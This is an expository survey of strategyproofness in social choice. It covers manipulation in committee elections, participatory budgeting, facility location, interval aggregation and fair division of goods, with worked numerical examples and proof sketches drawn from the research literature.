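The minimax rule can give one voter as much weight as a large majority. *Multiple Referenda and Multiwinner Elections Using Hamming Distances* (Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which 21 voters decide on four proposals and may adopt any number of them. Twenty voters want only the first two, and one wants only the last two. The minimax rule chooses an outcome that gives every voter her way on exactly two proposals, so the twenty lose on half the proposals to accommodate the one.

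Amanatidis and colleagues therefore study the order-weighted-average rules in between, which list the distances from largest to smallest and minimise their weighted sum. Putting weight only on the largest distance gives minimax.

Departing from the total objective soon gives voters a reason to lie. Suppose four voters decide on proposals w, x, y and z, and approve {x}, {x, z}, {x, y} and {x, y, z}. Adopting x with any selection of y and z puts the voters at distances 2, 1, 1 and 0, in decreasing order, so these four outcomes tie. If the tie-breaking rule adopts x, y and z, voter 1 is at distance 2. She then claims to approve only w, which no voter actually approves.

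| Outcome | Ordered distances after the lie | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 |
| x, y | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 |
| x, z | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 |
| x, y, z | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 6 |

With equal weights, the four outcomes still tie, and voter 1 gains nothing. If the weights never increase down the list and the largest distance has more weight than the smallest, the rule adopts only x, which is exactly what voter 1 wants.

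More generally, Amanatidis and colleagues show that a rule with non-increasing weights and a fixed order of candidates for ties is manipulable if the largest distance has more weight than the one two-thirds of the way down the list. If the weights strictly decrease and the group may elect any number of candidates, the rule is manipulable however ties are broken. The only rule in the family that they know to be strategyproof is the total objective.

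Small changes to the total objective also make the winner hard to compute. If the group may adopt any number of proposals, minimising the sum of all the distances except the smallest is NP-hard.

### Proportional committees

A group can give each faction seats in proportion to its size instead of protecting the worst-off individual. Electing the candidates with the most approvals does not achieve this. If there are three seats, and five voters approve a, b and c while four approve only d, the five get every seat. Proportional approval voting corrects this, but voters can gain by free-riding, which means not approving a candidate who would win anyway.

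*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with three seats. Three voters approve {a, b, c} and two approve {a, b, d}, and the rule elects a, b and c. If one of the last two voters reports only d, the rule elects a, b and d, and she gets three winners she likes instead of two.

Peters proved that the conflict is general. When there are at least three seats and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats, no rule meets all of the following conditions.

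- *Proportionality*: suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least a 1/k share of the voters approve only c, then c wins a seat.
- *Strategyproofness*: no voter can keep all the approved winners she has and gain another by leaving names off her ballot.
- *Weak efficiency*: a candidate nobody approves wins no seat if there are enough others to fill the committee.

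The theorem is strong because each of its conditions is deliberately weak. For example, the conditions do not cover adding false names, and they protect only factions that agree on a single candidate. Peters added weak efficiency as a condition after readers found a gap in the original proof.

A SAT solver found the core of the proof, which concerns three voters, three seats and four candidates. Suppose one voter approves a single candidate and the other two both approve all three remaining candidates. The first voter is a third of the electorate, so proportionality gives her candidate a seat. Her candidate must still win when the other two approve fewer of the remaining candidates, because otherwise a voter who likes all three could get them all elected by leaving some off her ballot. So a candidate always wins if only one voter approves it and she approves nobody else.

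| Step | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c | d | a, c, d |
| 2 | b | a, c | d | b, c, d |
| 3 | b | a | c, d | a, b, d |
| 4 | b | a, d | c | a, b, c |
| 5 | b | d | a, c | b, c, d |
| 6 | b | c, d | a | a, b, d |
| 7 | b | c | a, d | a, b, c |
| 8 | a, b | c | d | b, c, d |

In step 1, c and d must win, and the third seat goes to a or b. Suppose it goes to a (the other case is the same with the names exchanged). To reach step 2, voter 2 first adds a to her ballot. The committee must remain a, c and d, since she could get both her candidates by leaving a off. Voter 1 then drops a. Now b and d must win. If a took the third seat, voter 1 would have gained by dropping a, so the seat goes to c.

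Each later step repeats this exchange between the voter whose ballot has two names and one of the other voters. Step 8 has the same ballots as step 1 but a different committee, which is impossible because a rule assigns one outcome to each list of ballots. Peters extends the contradiction to larger elections by copying voters and adding candidates.

The theorem does not cover elections where the number of voters is not a multiple of the number of seats, and for small elections of this kind the solver found rules that satisfy the conditions. With at least k² voters, however, no rule satisfies them if the proportionality condition covers every faction larger than a 1/(k + 1) share of the voters, on any list of ballots.

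Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, proved the corresponding impossibility for parliamentary elections, in which voters approve parties and a party can win many seats. Their result covers all rules that treat voters alike. They then considered a weaker requirement, that a voter who approves none of the elected parties cannot gain by lying. Most common rules fail this too. The only Thiele rule that satisfies it is the *Chamberlin–Courant* rule, which maximises the number of voters with at least one approved winner. An unrepresented voter cannot gain under this rule because her honest ballot already counts in favour of every outcome that would represent her, so a lie cannot give any of them more support.

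### Projects with different costs

If all projects cost the same, letting residents vote on which ones a city funds is the same problem as electing a committee. The survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes that maximising total satisfaction is strategyproof in this case, and that strategyproofness is incompatible with even very weak forms of proportionality.

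When projects have unequal costs, a single voter can gain by lying under a rule that maximises total satisfaction. Suppose a city has a budget of 3 to spend on the following projects, and a voter's satisfaction is the number of funded projects she approves.

| Project | Cost | Approvals if all are honest | Approvals after one voter lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
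| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The city can fund either A or the three cheaper projects, B, C and D. With honest ballots, A wins 3 to 2. If one of the two supporters of B also approves C and D, the cheaper projects win 4 to 3, and her satisfaction rises from 0 to 1. True total satisfaction falls from 3 to 2.

The earlier proof of strategyproofness relied on a false approval only helping the falsely approved candidate win a seat. Here, falsely approving C and D also helps B get funded, because funding any of the three means giving up A, and all three then fit. Voters can still gain from false approvals when satisfaction is measured by the money spent on approved projects. Suppose A costs 3 and has one supporter, B costs 1 and has two, and C costs 2 and has none. Project A then wins by 3 to 2, but if a supporter of B also approves C, B and C win by 4 to 3.

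The problem disappears if the city can fund projects in part. In *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020), each voter divides the whole budget as she would like, and her satisfaction is the amount of her division that the outcome matches. Each project is split into one-dollar pieces, and a voter who wants to spend 40 dollars on a park approves its first 40 pieces. The city funds the pieces with the most approvals until the money runs out. Since all pieces cost the same, this is a committee election with one seat for each dollar, and it is both strategyproof and welfare-maximising.

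### How hard it is for a coalition to choose its ballots

Some organisations require each voter to approve a fixed number of candidates. Even a single voter can then gain by lying, since an honest ballot may waste an approval on a favourite who has no chance of winning. In *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (2008), Meir, Procaccia and colleagues found that one voter can quickly work out her best ballot when the number of approvals equals the number of seats, but that this is NP-hard for several other committee rules.

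*On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections*, by Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, extends the question to coalitions. In its opening example, a jury of seven chooses two pieces of music for a graduation ceremony, and each member approves two. The three junior members approve the same two pieces of film and game music. Two of the four senior members approve two pieces by Mozart and the other two approve two by Beethoven, so the juniors' pieces win by three approvals to two. If all four seniors instead approve the same Mozart piece and the same Beethoven piece, those two win with four approvals each.

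A coalition in a committee election has to compare many possible committees, and its members may disagree about them, whereas a coalition with one agreed candidate only has to work out whether that candidate can win. In the paper's model, each coalition member gives every candidate a value and judges a committee by the total value of its candidates. The coalition then maximises either its members' combined value or the value to its least satisfied member.

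The choice matters to the members themselves. Suppose jurors Ada and Ben can each approve one piece, and two pieces will win. Two other jurors approve the game music, and another approves Mozart's piano concerto.

| Piece | Value to Ada | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven's piano concerto | 10 | 1 |
| Mozart's clarinet concerto | 4 | 5 |
| Mozart's piano concerto | 0 | 7 |
| Game music | 0 | 0 |

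If both are honest, the game music and Mozart's piano concerto win, which is worth 0 to Ada and 7 to Ben. If Ben approves Beethoven instead, Beethoven and the game music win, which is worth 10 to Ada and 1 to Ben. The combined value rises from 7 to 11 and the lowest value rises from 0 to 1, but Ben loses 6, so he has no reason to take part unless Ada compensates him. In general, neither measure guarantees a manipulation that benefits every member, but the worst-off measure does when honesty would leave each member with nothing and some joint lie would give each of them something, as in the first example with five voters.

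#### Maximising the combined value

A coalition can use a fast method to maximise its combined value. The method tries every candidate as the weakest winner, with every possible final score. Each choice determines how many extra approvals any other candidate needs to win a seat. The coalition then looks for the most valuable set of candidates it can elect with the approvals it has. This is a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and here the weights are the approvals needed. Such problems are hard when the weights are huge, but the search is quick here because no candidate needs more approvals than the coalition has members. Each member must use all of her approvals, so the method also has to place any left over, and it tries to give them to candidates who are certain to win or lose anyway.

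The task is even simpler if each voter approves as many candidates as there are seats, because the members can then all cast the same ballot, naming exactly the committee they want.

#### Protecting the coalition's worst-off member

If the coalition instead maximises the value to its least satisfied member, finding the right ballots is NP-hard, even if members only like or dislike each candidate. Suppose many candidates are tied for k seats and the coalition can decide which of them win. Deciding whether some k of them include at least one candidate that each member likes is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

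The hardness does not depend on the tie-breaking rule. In the proof, the coalition's approvals lift the chosen candidates above the others, so no tie remains, and the coalition gives its spare approvals to candidates who cannot win.

Tie-breaking can still add difficulty. Researchers often assume that ties are broken in the coalition's favour, to find the best result it could hope for, or against it, to find the result it could guarantee. When the coalition judges outcomes by its members' combined value, a fixed order of candidates reproduces either assumption, because the coalition can sort the candidates by their total value to it.

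No such order exists for the worst-off member. Suppose the first three pieces in the table tie. If one seat is open, the best choice is Mozart's clarinet concerto, with a lowest value of 4. If two are open, the best pair is the two piano concertos, worth 10 to Ada and 8 to Ben, so the clarinet concerto is no longer chosen. Finding the most favourable tie-break is NP-hard, but the least favourable is easy to find by checking, for each member in turn, which of the tied candidates she values least.

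Bredereck and colleagues give a method that solves the coalition's problem in manageable time when the coalition has few members and they use few different values. For example, three people who either like or dislike each candidate need to distinguish only eight types of candidate, however many are standing. A small coalition is not enough if its members assign many different values. When the committee is small, one can try every possible set of winners, but the exponent in the running time grows with the number of seats. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method avoids such growth, even when the coalition is also small.

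## Placing a facility on a line, and when individual protection extends to groups

Points along a road have a natural order, unlike candidates for a committee. If people differ only in where on the road they want a facility, this order lets a group minimise the total distance between the facility and their preferred points without giving any coalition a reason to lie.

Suppose five people live at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 of a road and want a library close to home. Each reports a position, and her cost is the distance from her home to the library. The model also covers choices such as a tax rate, where a person's position is the rate she prefers. Three natural objectives each select a different place for the library.

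| Objective | Place | Total distance | Largest distance | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance | 3 (the median) | 15 | 7 | 71 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 4 (the mean) | 16 | 6 | 66 |
| Smallest largest distance | 5 (the midpoint of the extremes) | 17 | 5 | 71 |

The median minimises the total distance because moving the library in either direction takes it further from at least three people and closer to at most two. With an even number of people, every point from one middle position to the other gives the same total, and by convention the rule picks the left middle position.

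### Why no coalition gains by moving the median

Suppose a coalition moves the library from 3 to somewhere further right. Three of the five people live at 3 or to its left, so the median moves right only if at least one of them reports a position to the right of 3. That person is in the coalition and ends up further from the library. The same argument applies to moves to the left. Every coalition that changes the outcome therefore includes somebody who loses, so the median is strongly group strategyproof. Approval voting for a single winner is not, because a coalition can benefit some of its members with the help of others who neither gain nor lose.

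The proof requires only that preferences be *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one favourite point and, of any two points on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. She may dislike a facility one kilometre north of her favourite point more than one the same distance south.

The claim that the median minimises total cost is less robust, because it requires each kilometre to cost everybody the same. Suppose Ada lives at 0, Ben and Cleo live at 10, and each kilometre costs Ada three times as much as it costs the others. The total cost is then smallest at 0, although the median is 10. A rule that asked people how much they mind travelling and minimised the reported total would give people an incentive to exaggerate.

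#### Moulin's generalised medians

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of rules. *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) describes them as median voting with extra dummy voters, whose positions the organisers fix in advance. These are the only strategyproof rules that treat people alike and consider only their favourite points, and all of them are also group strategyproof.

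With five people, four dummies are enough for every efficient rule of this kind. Two dummies at each end of the road give the ordinary median. Four at the left end give the leftmost person's position. Four at kilometre 5 give kilometre 5 if people live on both sides of that point, and otherwise the home nearest to it.

A group can also carry out such a rule through yes-or-no votes. It starts at the left end and asks at each point who wants to move further right, stopping when the number of supporters falls below a set threshold. The threshold may rise as the group moves right but must not fall. For the ordinary median of five people, it is always three.

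### Exaggeration under the mean and the midpoint

If two people live at 0 and 1, the midpoint rule puts the facility at 0.5. The second person can move it to her own location, 1, by reporting 2. In the example with five people, the resident at 6 can do the same by reporting 12.

The same tactic works under the mean. If the resident at 6 reports 16, the mean moves from 4 to 6. If the road ends at 10, she can still move the mean to 4.8 by reporting 10. Under both rules, a more extreme report moves the outcome further, whereas the median depends only on how many people are on each side of it.

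The mean settles at a predictable place even when everyone reports strategically. Suppose three people live at 0, 1 and 8 on a ten-kilometre road. Those at 0 and 1 report 0, the third reports 10, and the mean is 3.33, whereas honest reports would give 3. Nobody can do better by changing their report, because each has already moved the mean as far towards their home as the road allows. A generalised median with dummies at 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10 would select the same place from honest reports. The two rules agree in this way for any group if the dummies are evenly spaced, so a group that averages its reports could use such a median to get the same result without anyone lying.

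### Approximating the smallest largest distance

No strategyproof rule always selects the midpoint. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) show how close such a rule can get, using approximation ratios like those for minimax committees.

Any point between the two outermost homes has a ratio of at most 2, because nobody is further from it than the distance between those homes, and the greatest distance from the midpoint is half of that. Choosing the leftmost home or the median therefore has a ratio of 2.

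No deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. Suppose two people live at 0 and 1 and a rule puts the facility at 0.6. (If it picks a point in the left half, the mirror image of the argument applies.) Suppose instead that the second person lives at 0.6. The smallest possible largest distance is then 0.3, so a rule with a ratio below 2 must put the facility strictly between 0 and 0.6. But she can report 1 and get the facility exactly where she lives, so the rule is not strategyproof. The median, which minimises total distance, therefore also gives the worst-off member the best guarantee possible under a deterministic strategyproof rule.

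Procaccia and Tennenholtz do better with a lottery that selects the leftmost home with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. For homes at 0 and 1, the expected largest distance is 3/4, which is 3/2 times the optimum of 1/2. They prove as follows that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a smaller ratio.

1. Two people live at 0 and 1. Wherever the facility lands, their distances add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the person at 1, has an expected distance of at least 1/2.
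2. If she reports 2, the facility's expected distance from 1 must still be at least 1/2, or she would gain by lying.
3. Suppose instead that someone really lives at 2. The midpoint is now 1, and the largest distance is 1 plus the facility's distance from that midpoint. Its expected value is therefore at least 3/2, whereas the optimum is 1.

The lottery is group strategyproof in the weak sense. Any coalition can widen the range between the outermost reports, but this helps none of its members. It can narrow the range only if it includes an outermost resident. If only one of the two outermost residents reports a position further in, she loses. If both do, their expected distances still add up to the same total, so they cannot both gain.

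Under the lottery, however, people can misreport to help someone else at no loss to themselves. Suppose three people live at 0, 5 and 10, and the outer two report 4 and 6. Their own expected distances remain 5, but the middle person's falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Choosing the median or the leftmost home rules out this kind of manipulation.

### Where the total objective stops working

#### Two facilities

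Suppose a town builds two libraries along a road and everybody uses the nearer one. Four people live at kilometres 0, 10, 10 and 20. The total distance is smallest with one library at 10 and the other at 0 or 20, which leaves one person with a 10-kilometre journey. If that is the person at 20, she can report 21. The total distance then appears to be 11 with the second library at 0 but only 10 with it at 21, so the libraries go to 10 and 21, and her journey falls to 1 kilometre. If the tie-break disfavours the person at 0, he can gain in the same way by reporting −1. Choosing between the two solutions by coin toss does not remove the incentive to misreport.

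When there is only one library, a person's report affects only which side of the median they are on. Adding a second library means the report also affects who shares a library, so a person can gain by claiming to live too far from the others to share one.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that every deterministic strategyproof rule for two facilities has an approximation ratio for total distance of at least 3/2, minus an amount that shrinks as the group grows. The best such rule they found builds at the two outermost homes. No coalition can gain under this rule, because only the outermost residents can pull a facility inwards, and they already have one at home. But the total distance can be far above the minimum. If one person lives at 0, eight live at 1 and one lives at 100, the rule gives a total of 8, whereas building at 1 and 100 gives a total of 1.

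Dimitris Fotakis and Christos Tzamos later proved that, with two facilities and five or more people, every deterministic strategyproof rule with a bounded ratio either has a dictator or builds at the two outermost homes. The best ratio for n people is n − 2, as in the example with ten. With three or more facilities, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike has a bounded ratio.

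When the aim is to minimise the largest distance, building at the two outermost homes has a ratio of 2, and no deterministic strategyproof rule does better when there are at least three people. Procaccia and Tennenholtz found a lottery with a ratio of 5/3, but they proved only that no individual can gain by lying.

#### Several positions per person

Minimising total distance is also not strategyproof with a single facility if one person cares about several places, as an estate agent does. Ada owns two houses at 0 and one at 10, and Ben owns two at 10. The facility goes at the median of all five, which is 10, so Ada's houses are a combined distance of 20 from it. If she claims that all three are at 0, the median moves to 0 and her combined distance falls to 10, because the facility is now at two of her houses instead of one.

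#### The plane

On a map with two dimensions, the result depends on how people travel. Suppose they travel in straight lines. Ben lives at (0, 0), Dan at (10, 0), Ada at (8, 4) and Cleo at (2, −4). The point with the smallest total distance to their homes is (5, 0), where the line from Ada to Cleo crosses the line from Ben to Dan. It is 5 kilometres from Ada. If she claims to live at (11, 2), the crossing moves to (8, 0), only 4 kilometres from her real home. One person can therefore gain by lying when the facility is placed in the plane to minimise total distance.

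Now suppose people travel along a grid of streets, so that their distance is the east–west distance plus the north–south distance. Placing the library at the median of each coordinate minimises total distance, and this rule is group strategyproof. If a coalition moves the library a kilometres east and b kilometres north, at least one member must live no further east than the old site. She loses a kilometres and gains at most b, so she benefits only if b exceeds a. Another member must live no further north than the old site and benefits only if a exceeds b, so they cannot both benefit. In three dimensions, someone who loses on one coordinate can gain on two, as in the five-person vote trade over three propositions.

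Taking the median of each coordinate is also strategyproof for people who travel in straight lines, because a lie can only move a coordinate of the library further from the liar's own. The rule no longer minimises their total distance, however. Coalitions can also gain by lying. Suppose Ada lives at (0, 0), Ben at (10, 10) and Cleo at (10, 0). The rule chooses Cleo's home, which is 10 kilometres from both Ada and Ben. If Ada and Ben both report (5, 5), the library goes there, about 7.1 kilometres from each of them.

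Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, cite a theorem that leaves little hope of repairing this. When two people each rank the points of a triangle by straight-line distance from their own favourite, every group strategyproof rule that can select any point of the triangle is dictatorial.

### When resisting individuals means resisting groups

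Strategyproof rules on a line also resist manipulation by groups, whereas those in the plane may not. Le Breton and Zaporozhets trace the difference to the set of preferences that people might have. They call the set *rich* if it meets a condition on every pair of options x and y, where y is the favourite under some preference in the set. Whenever a preference in the set ranks y above x, the set must contain a preference under which y is the favourite and x is strictly better than every other option it previously beat or equalled.

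If the set is rich, every strategyproof rule is group strategyproof. Suppose instead that a strategyproof rule selects x when everyone reports honestly, but a coalition whose members all prefer y to x can get y by lying together.

1. Change the members' true preferences one at a time to the new kind, with y as the favourite and x improved. The outcome remains x. If it changed to some w that the member used to like better than x, she could have gained earlier by reporting the new preference. If she did not like w better, she now strictly prefers x and can get it by reporting the old preference.
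2. Now start from the joint lie, which produces y, and change the members' reports one at a time to the same new preferences. The outcome remains y, since otherwise a member whose favourite is y would do better by reporting her earlier lie.
3. Both sequences end with the same list of preferences but with different outcomes, which is impossible.

The set of all single-peaked preferences is rich. Suppose someone's favourite point is 6 and she judges points by distance, so she prefers 4 to 9. Richness then requires a preference that has its peak at 4 and ranks 9 above 3. Such a preference exists if she can strongly dislike going left of 4 and hardly mind going right. If only distance matters, no such preference exists, because 3 is closer to 4 than 9 is. The set of distance-based preferences is therefore not rich, although no coalition can gain by misreporting under the median. Richness guarantees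 the equivalence but is not necessary for it.

#### Sequential inclusion

*Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) uses a condition called sequential inclusion, which applies to the preferences people actually have and does not require other preferences to be possible. Suppose truthful reports lead to z, and every member of a coalition prefers y. The condition implies that one member can go first, in the sense that every outcome she finds no better than z is worse than y for every other member.

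Suppose she is the first to switch to her part of the joint lie. Under a strategyproof rule, the new outcome is no better for her than z. The other members of the coalition therefore still prefer y to it, and they form a smaller coalition that can reach y by a joint lie. If the condition holds for every list of preferences, we can repeat the argument until only one person is left, who gains by lying alone. Strategyproofness rules this out.

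Single-peaked preferences pass this test. Suppose the library is at 10, and three people at 2, 4 and 6 would all prefer it at 5. The person at 2 can go first because she finds no site above 10 or below −6 better than the present one, and the other two find all such sites worse than 5. In general, if members judge sites by distance, the member furthest from the present site can go first.

Preferences over several separate issues fail the test. The home example of Ada, Ben and Cleo has two such issues, the east–west position and the north–south position. If Ada alone switches to (5, 5), the library moves to (10, 5). This is worse for her but better for Ben than the place they agreed on, so he no longer wants to go through with the plan. If Ben switches first, the library moves to (5, 0), and Ada has what she wants. Neither wants to switch first, because doing so helps the other and brings nothing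 in return. Le Breton and Zaporozhets reach the same conclusion through their own condition, richness, which no set of such separable preferences satisfies.

#### What the equivalence covers

The equivalence also holds for *single-dipped* preferences, which suit a nuisance such as a waste dump. Each person has a least favourite point and likes other points more the further they are from it. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) extends the equivalence to cases where some people want the facility nearby and others want it far away. Berga, Moreno and Barberà find a common structure behind similar equivalences in matching, house allocation and auctions in *Group Strategy-Proofness in Private Good Economies*.

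Where strategyproofness and group strategyproofness are equivalent, it does not matter whether we count coalitions whose members would break their word, a question that vote trading left open. Any requirement that ignores such coalitions is at least as strong as strategyproofness and no stronger than group strategyproofness, so it is equivalent to both.

Le Breton and Zaporozhets's theorem does not guarantee that a good rule exists. They apply it to dividing a fixed budget among three public goods, where people prefer balanced mixtures. The set of preferences is rich, but the only strategyproof rules that can produce every division are dictatorial. With two goods, the possible divisions form a line, and the median works again.

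The equivalence also fails in an idealised population so large that no individual affects the outcome. Every rule that treats people alike, however perverse, is then strategyproof. Hellwig's example is a rule that provides less of a public good the more strongly everybody wants it. No single person can gain by lying, but everyone would gain if they all understated their wishes. He therefore argues that rules for large electorates should be group strategyproof. Even in a population of a million, one person has only about a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome, and few people would take that into account.

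### Residents who do not care

The median's strong protection depends on everybody having a favourite point. De and colleagues add people who are indifferent to the whole road. Every efficient strategyproof rule is still weakly group strategyproof, including the median of the people who care, but the median loses its strong protection. Suppose Ada lives at 0, Ben lives at 10 and Cleo is indifferent. The median is 0 by convention, so the library goes there. If Cleo claims to want 10, the library moves to 10, and Ben gains while Cleo loses nothing.

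De and colleagues describe all the rules that prevent such favours when there are at least three people and every point can win. Only *target rules with a default* rule out lies by one or two people, including lies from which one of the two gains nothing. The organisers fix a target, which the rule selects if it lies between the outermost favourites of the people who care. Otherwise, the rule selects the favourite nearest to the target. If nobody cares, it selects a fixed default. These rules are the generalised medians with all dummies in one place, and they withstand coalitions of any size. An indifferent person who pretends to care can only widen the range of favourites, which either changes nothing or moves the outcome away from everybody who cares.

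Target rules ignore how many people want each point, so they can make the total distance much larger than necessary. If 99 people live at 0, one lives at 10 and the target is 5, the library goes to 5. The total distance is then 500, compared with 10 if the library were at the median, 0.

### Choosing an interval

Some decisions require two points on a line, such as a meeting's start and end times. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, assumes that each person has a favourite interval and likes any other interval better as its start and end move towards those of her favourite. The rule must depend only on the favourite intervals. Taking the median start and the median end always produces a valid interval and is strategyproof.

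The rule is also efficient if the number of people is odd. Fewer than half of the people want an earlier start and fewer than half want an earlier end, so at least one person wants neither and would lose if both were moved earlier. Similar counting rules out changes in the other directions. Yu proves that it is the only efficient and strategyproof rule that treats people alike.

With an even number of people, no such rule exists. For two people, the requirements leave only two candidate rules. The first takes the earlier start and the earlier end, and the second takes the later start and the later end. Suppose Ada wants 9:00–17:00 and Ben wants 12:00–13:00. The first rule selects 9:00–13:00, but if Ada minds a wrong start and a wrong end equally, and Ben minds a wrong start twice as much as a wrong end, both prefer 12:00–17:00. The second rule selects 12:00–17:00, but if Ada's and Ben's attitudes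 to these errors are swapped, both prefer 9:00–13:00. Letting the rule take such differences into account does not help, because strategyproof rules that can produce every interval must ignore them.

Even with an odd number of people, a group can gain by misreporting when a meeting's start and end are each set by the median. Suppose Ada wants 9:00–15:00, Ben wants 12:00–18:00 and Cleo wants 12:00–15:00. The medians give 12:00–15:00. Ada counts each hour of error in the start as 2 and each hour in the end as 1, and Ben does the reverse, so each has a weighted error of 6. If Ada and Ben both report 9:00–18:00, the meeting runs from 9:00 to 18:00 and each has a weighted error of 3, because the three-hour error is now in the time they care less about.

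Yu shows that only two kinds of rule prevent such trades. One kind fixes the start or the end in advance, so that people choose only the other, which reduces the problem to choosing one point on a line. The other kind lets one person decide, possibly within limits. So with two or more people, no group strategyproof rule is efficient and also treats people equally.

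## Dividing goods that each person either likes or does not

Groups can do much better when they divide separate goods, such as books or concert tickets, than when they choose an interval together. In the simplest model, each good goes whole to one person or to nobody, and each person either likes it or does not. People report the goods they like on an approval ballot, but a person's satisfaction is now the number of goods she likes in her own share.

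### One division for three objectives

A division is efficient exactly when every good that somebody likes goes to a person who likes it. If there are ten goods that each have at least one person who likes them, every efficient division has a total satisfaction of ten, the maximum possible. Every efficient division therefore maximises total satisfaction, however unequal it is.

*Serial dictatorship* is one rule that always maximises the total. The first person takes everything she likes, the second takes everything he likes from the rest, and so on. No coalition can gain under this rule, because its earliest member already gets every good she likes among those left by the people ahead of her. But if everyone likes every good, the first person gets them all.

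Other ways of choosing among the efficient divisions can reward lying. Suppose Ada likes x, y and z, and Ben likes x and y. Among the people who list a good on their ballots, the one who lists the fewest goods gets it, with ties going to Ada. If both are truthful, Ben gets x and y, and Ada gets z. If Ada leaves z off her ballot, she gets x and y instead.

Leximin and Nash welfare both spread the goods more evenly. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, use a graph to test whether a division could be more even. The graph has an arrow from each person to everyone who holds a good she likes. Suppose Ada likes p, q and r and holds all three, Ben likes r and s and holds s, and Cleo likes only s and holds nothing. The arrows here go from Cleo to Ben and from Ben to Ada. If Ada passes r to Ben and Ben passes s to Cleo, Ada's satisfaction falls from 3 to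 2, Cleo's rises from 0 to 1, and Ben's stays at 1.

Passing goods along a chain of arrows in this way always moves one unit of satisfaction from the person at its end to the person at its start. If they have a and b goods, the product of their satisfactions changes from ab to (a − 1)(b + 1), which is larger exactly when a is at least b + 2. An efficient division maximises Nash welfare if and only if no chain leads from one person to another with at least two goods more. (When somebody must go without, Nash welfare by convention first maximises the number of people who get something, then the product of their satisfactions.)

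Leximin improves under exactly the same transfers, and the two objectives select the same divisions. They can disagree elsewhere, as they did when Ada, Ben and Cleo rated four options. In *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026) note that in this model the same divisions also maximise the sum of any strictly concave function of each person's satisfaction, such as its square root. Leximin first maximises the lowest satisfaction, so a single division meets the total, worst-off and Nash objectives.

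### A rule that resists coalitions

Several divisions may be Nash-optimal. If two people like the same three goods, for example, either of them may get two and the other gets one. The rule of Halpern and colleagues puts the people in a fixed order and selects the Nash-optimal division that is best for the first person, then for the second, and so on. It withholds goods that nobody claims to like. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige found the same rule independently.

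The rule is fast to compute. Known methods quickly find a Nash-optimal division. The computation then takes each person in order and checks for a chain to a later person with exactly one good more. Passing goods along the chain swaps the two people's satisfactions, and one pass through the group is enough. *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* (Suksompong and Teh, 2022) instead adds the goods one at a time. Each new good that somebody likes raises exactly one person's satisfaction by 1, though others may have to exchange goods. With n people and m goods, the running time grows at most in proportion to mn(m + n²).

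Halpern and colleagues proved that the rule is group strategyproof. A later proof by Suksompong and Teh compares the division after honest reports with the division after a joint lie that is assumed to benefit every member of a coalition.

1. Take a coalition member and a good she likes that she holds only after the lie. Somebody held it before, because the rule withholds only goods that nobody likes when everyone is honest. That person either ends up with fewer goods or gets a replacement, which came from somebody else. Tracing the goods backwards, and ignoring exchanges that go round in a circle, leads to a person who ends up with fewer goods. Call him Ben. He is not in the coalition, because all its members gain.
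2. Now follow the goods forwards from Ben to the first coalition member on the chain, and call her Ada. Everybody between them reports honestly, so the goods could move along this chain in either direction without going to anyone who dislikes them.
3. With honest reports, the rule did not move goods from Ben to Ada. Ben therefore had at most one good more than Ada, and if he had exactly one more, he comes before her in the order.
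4. After the lie, the rule did not move the goods back from Ada to Ben. Ada therefore has at most one good more than Ben, and if she has exactly one more, she comes before him in the order.
5. Ben has lost at least one good and Ada has gained at least one. If Ben had k goods before the lie, Ada had at least k − 1. Afterwards he has at most k − 1 and she has at least k. Both differences must then be exactly one, so Ben comes before Ada and Ada comes before Ben, which is impossible.

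The proof also covers people with unequal claims, such as districts of different sizes. The rule then raises each person's satisfaction to the power of her entitlement before multiplying. If Ada is entitled to three times as much as Ben and both like all four goods, she gets three and he gets one. Leximin does not adapt as well. If it compares satisfactions divided by entitlements, it gives a single good to the person with the smaller entitlement, because that produces the larger ratio.

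### Why hiding a preference does not pay

Under leximin, a person can gain by free-riding in shared decisions because she still enjoys the option she denies liking. When goods are divided, each good satisfies only the person who receives it, so she cannot enjoy a good she denies liking. If that good would have gone to somebody else, her denial does not change her satisfaction. If it would have gone to her, she loses it, and any replacement the rule gives her at best restores her satisfaction. Falsely claiming to like a good does not help her, because the rule counts the unwanted good as part of her satisfaction.

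This protection depends on withholding the goods that nobody claims. Halpern and colleagues show that no rule that always selects a Nash-optimal division and hands out every good is strategyproof. In their example, Ada and Ben both claim to like only goods 1 and 2 out of six. Each gets one of these, and either Ada or Ben must also get at least two of the four unclaimed goods. Suppose Ada gets goods 1, 3 and 4. If she really likes goods 1 to 4, an honest report would bring her only two of them, goods 3 and 4, because the rule would give Ben goods 1 and 2 so that each person has two goods they like. By hiding her liking for goods 3 and 4, she gets three goods she likes instead of two.

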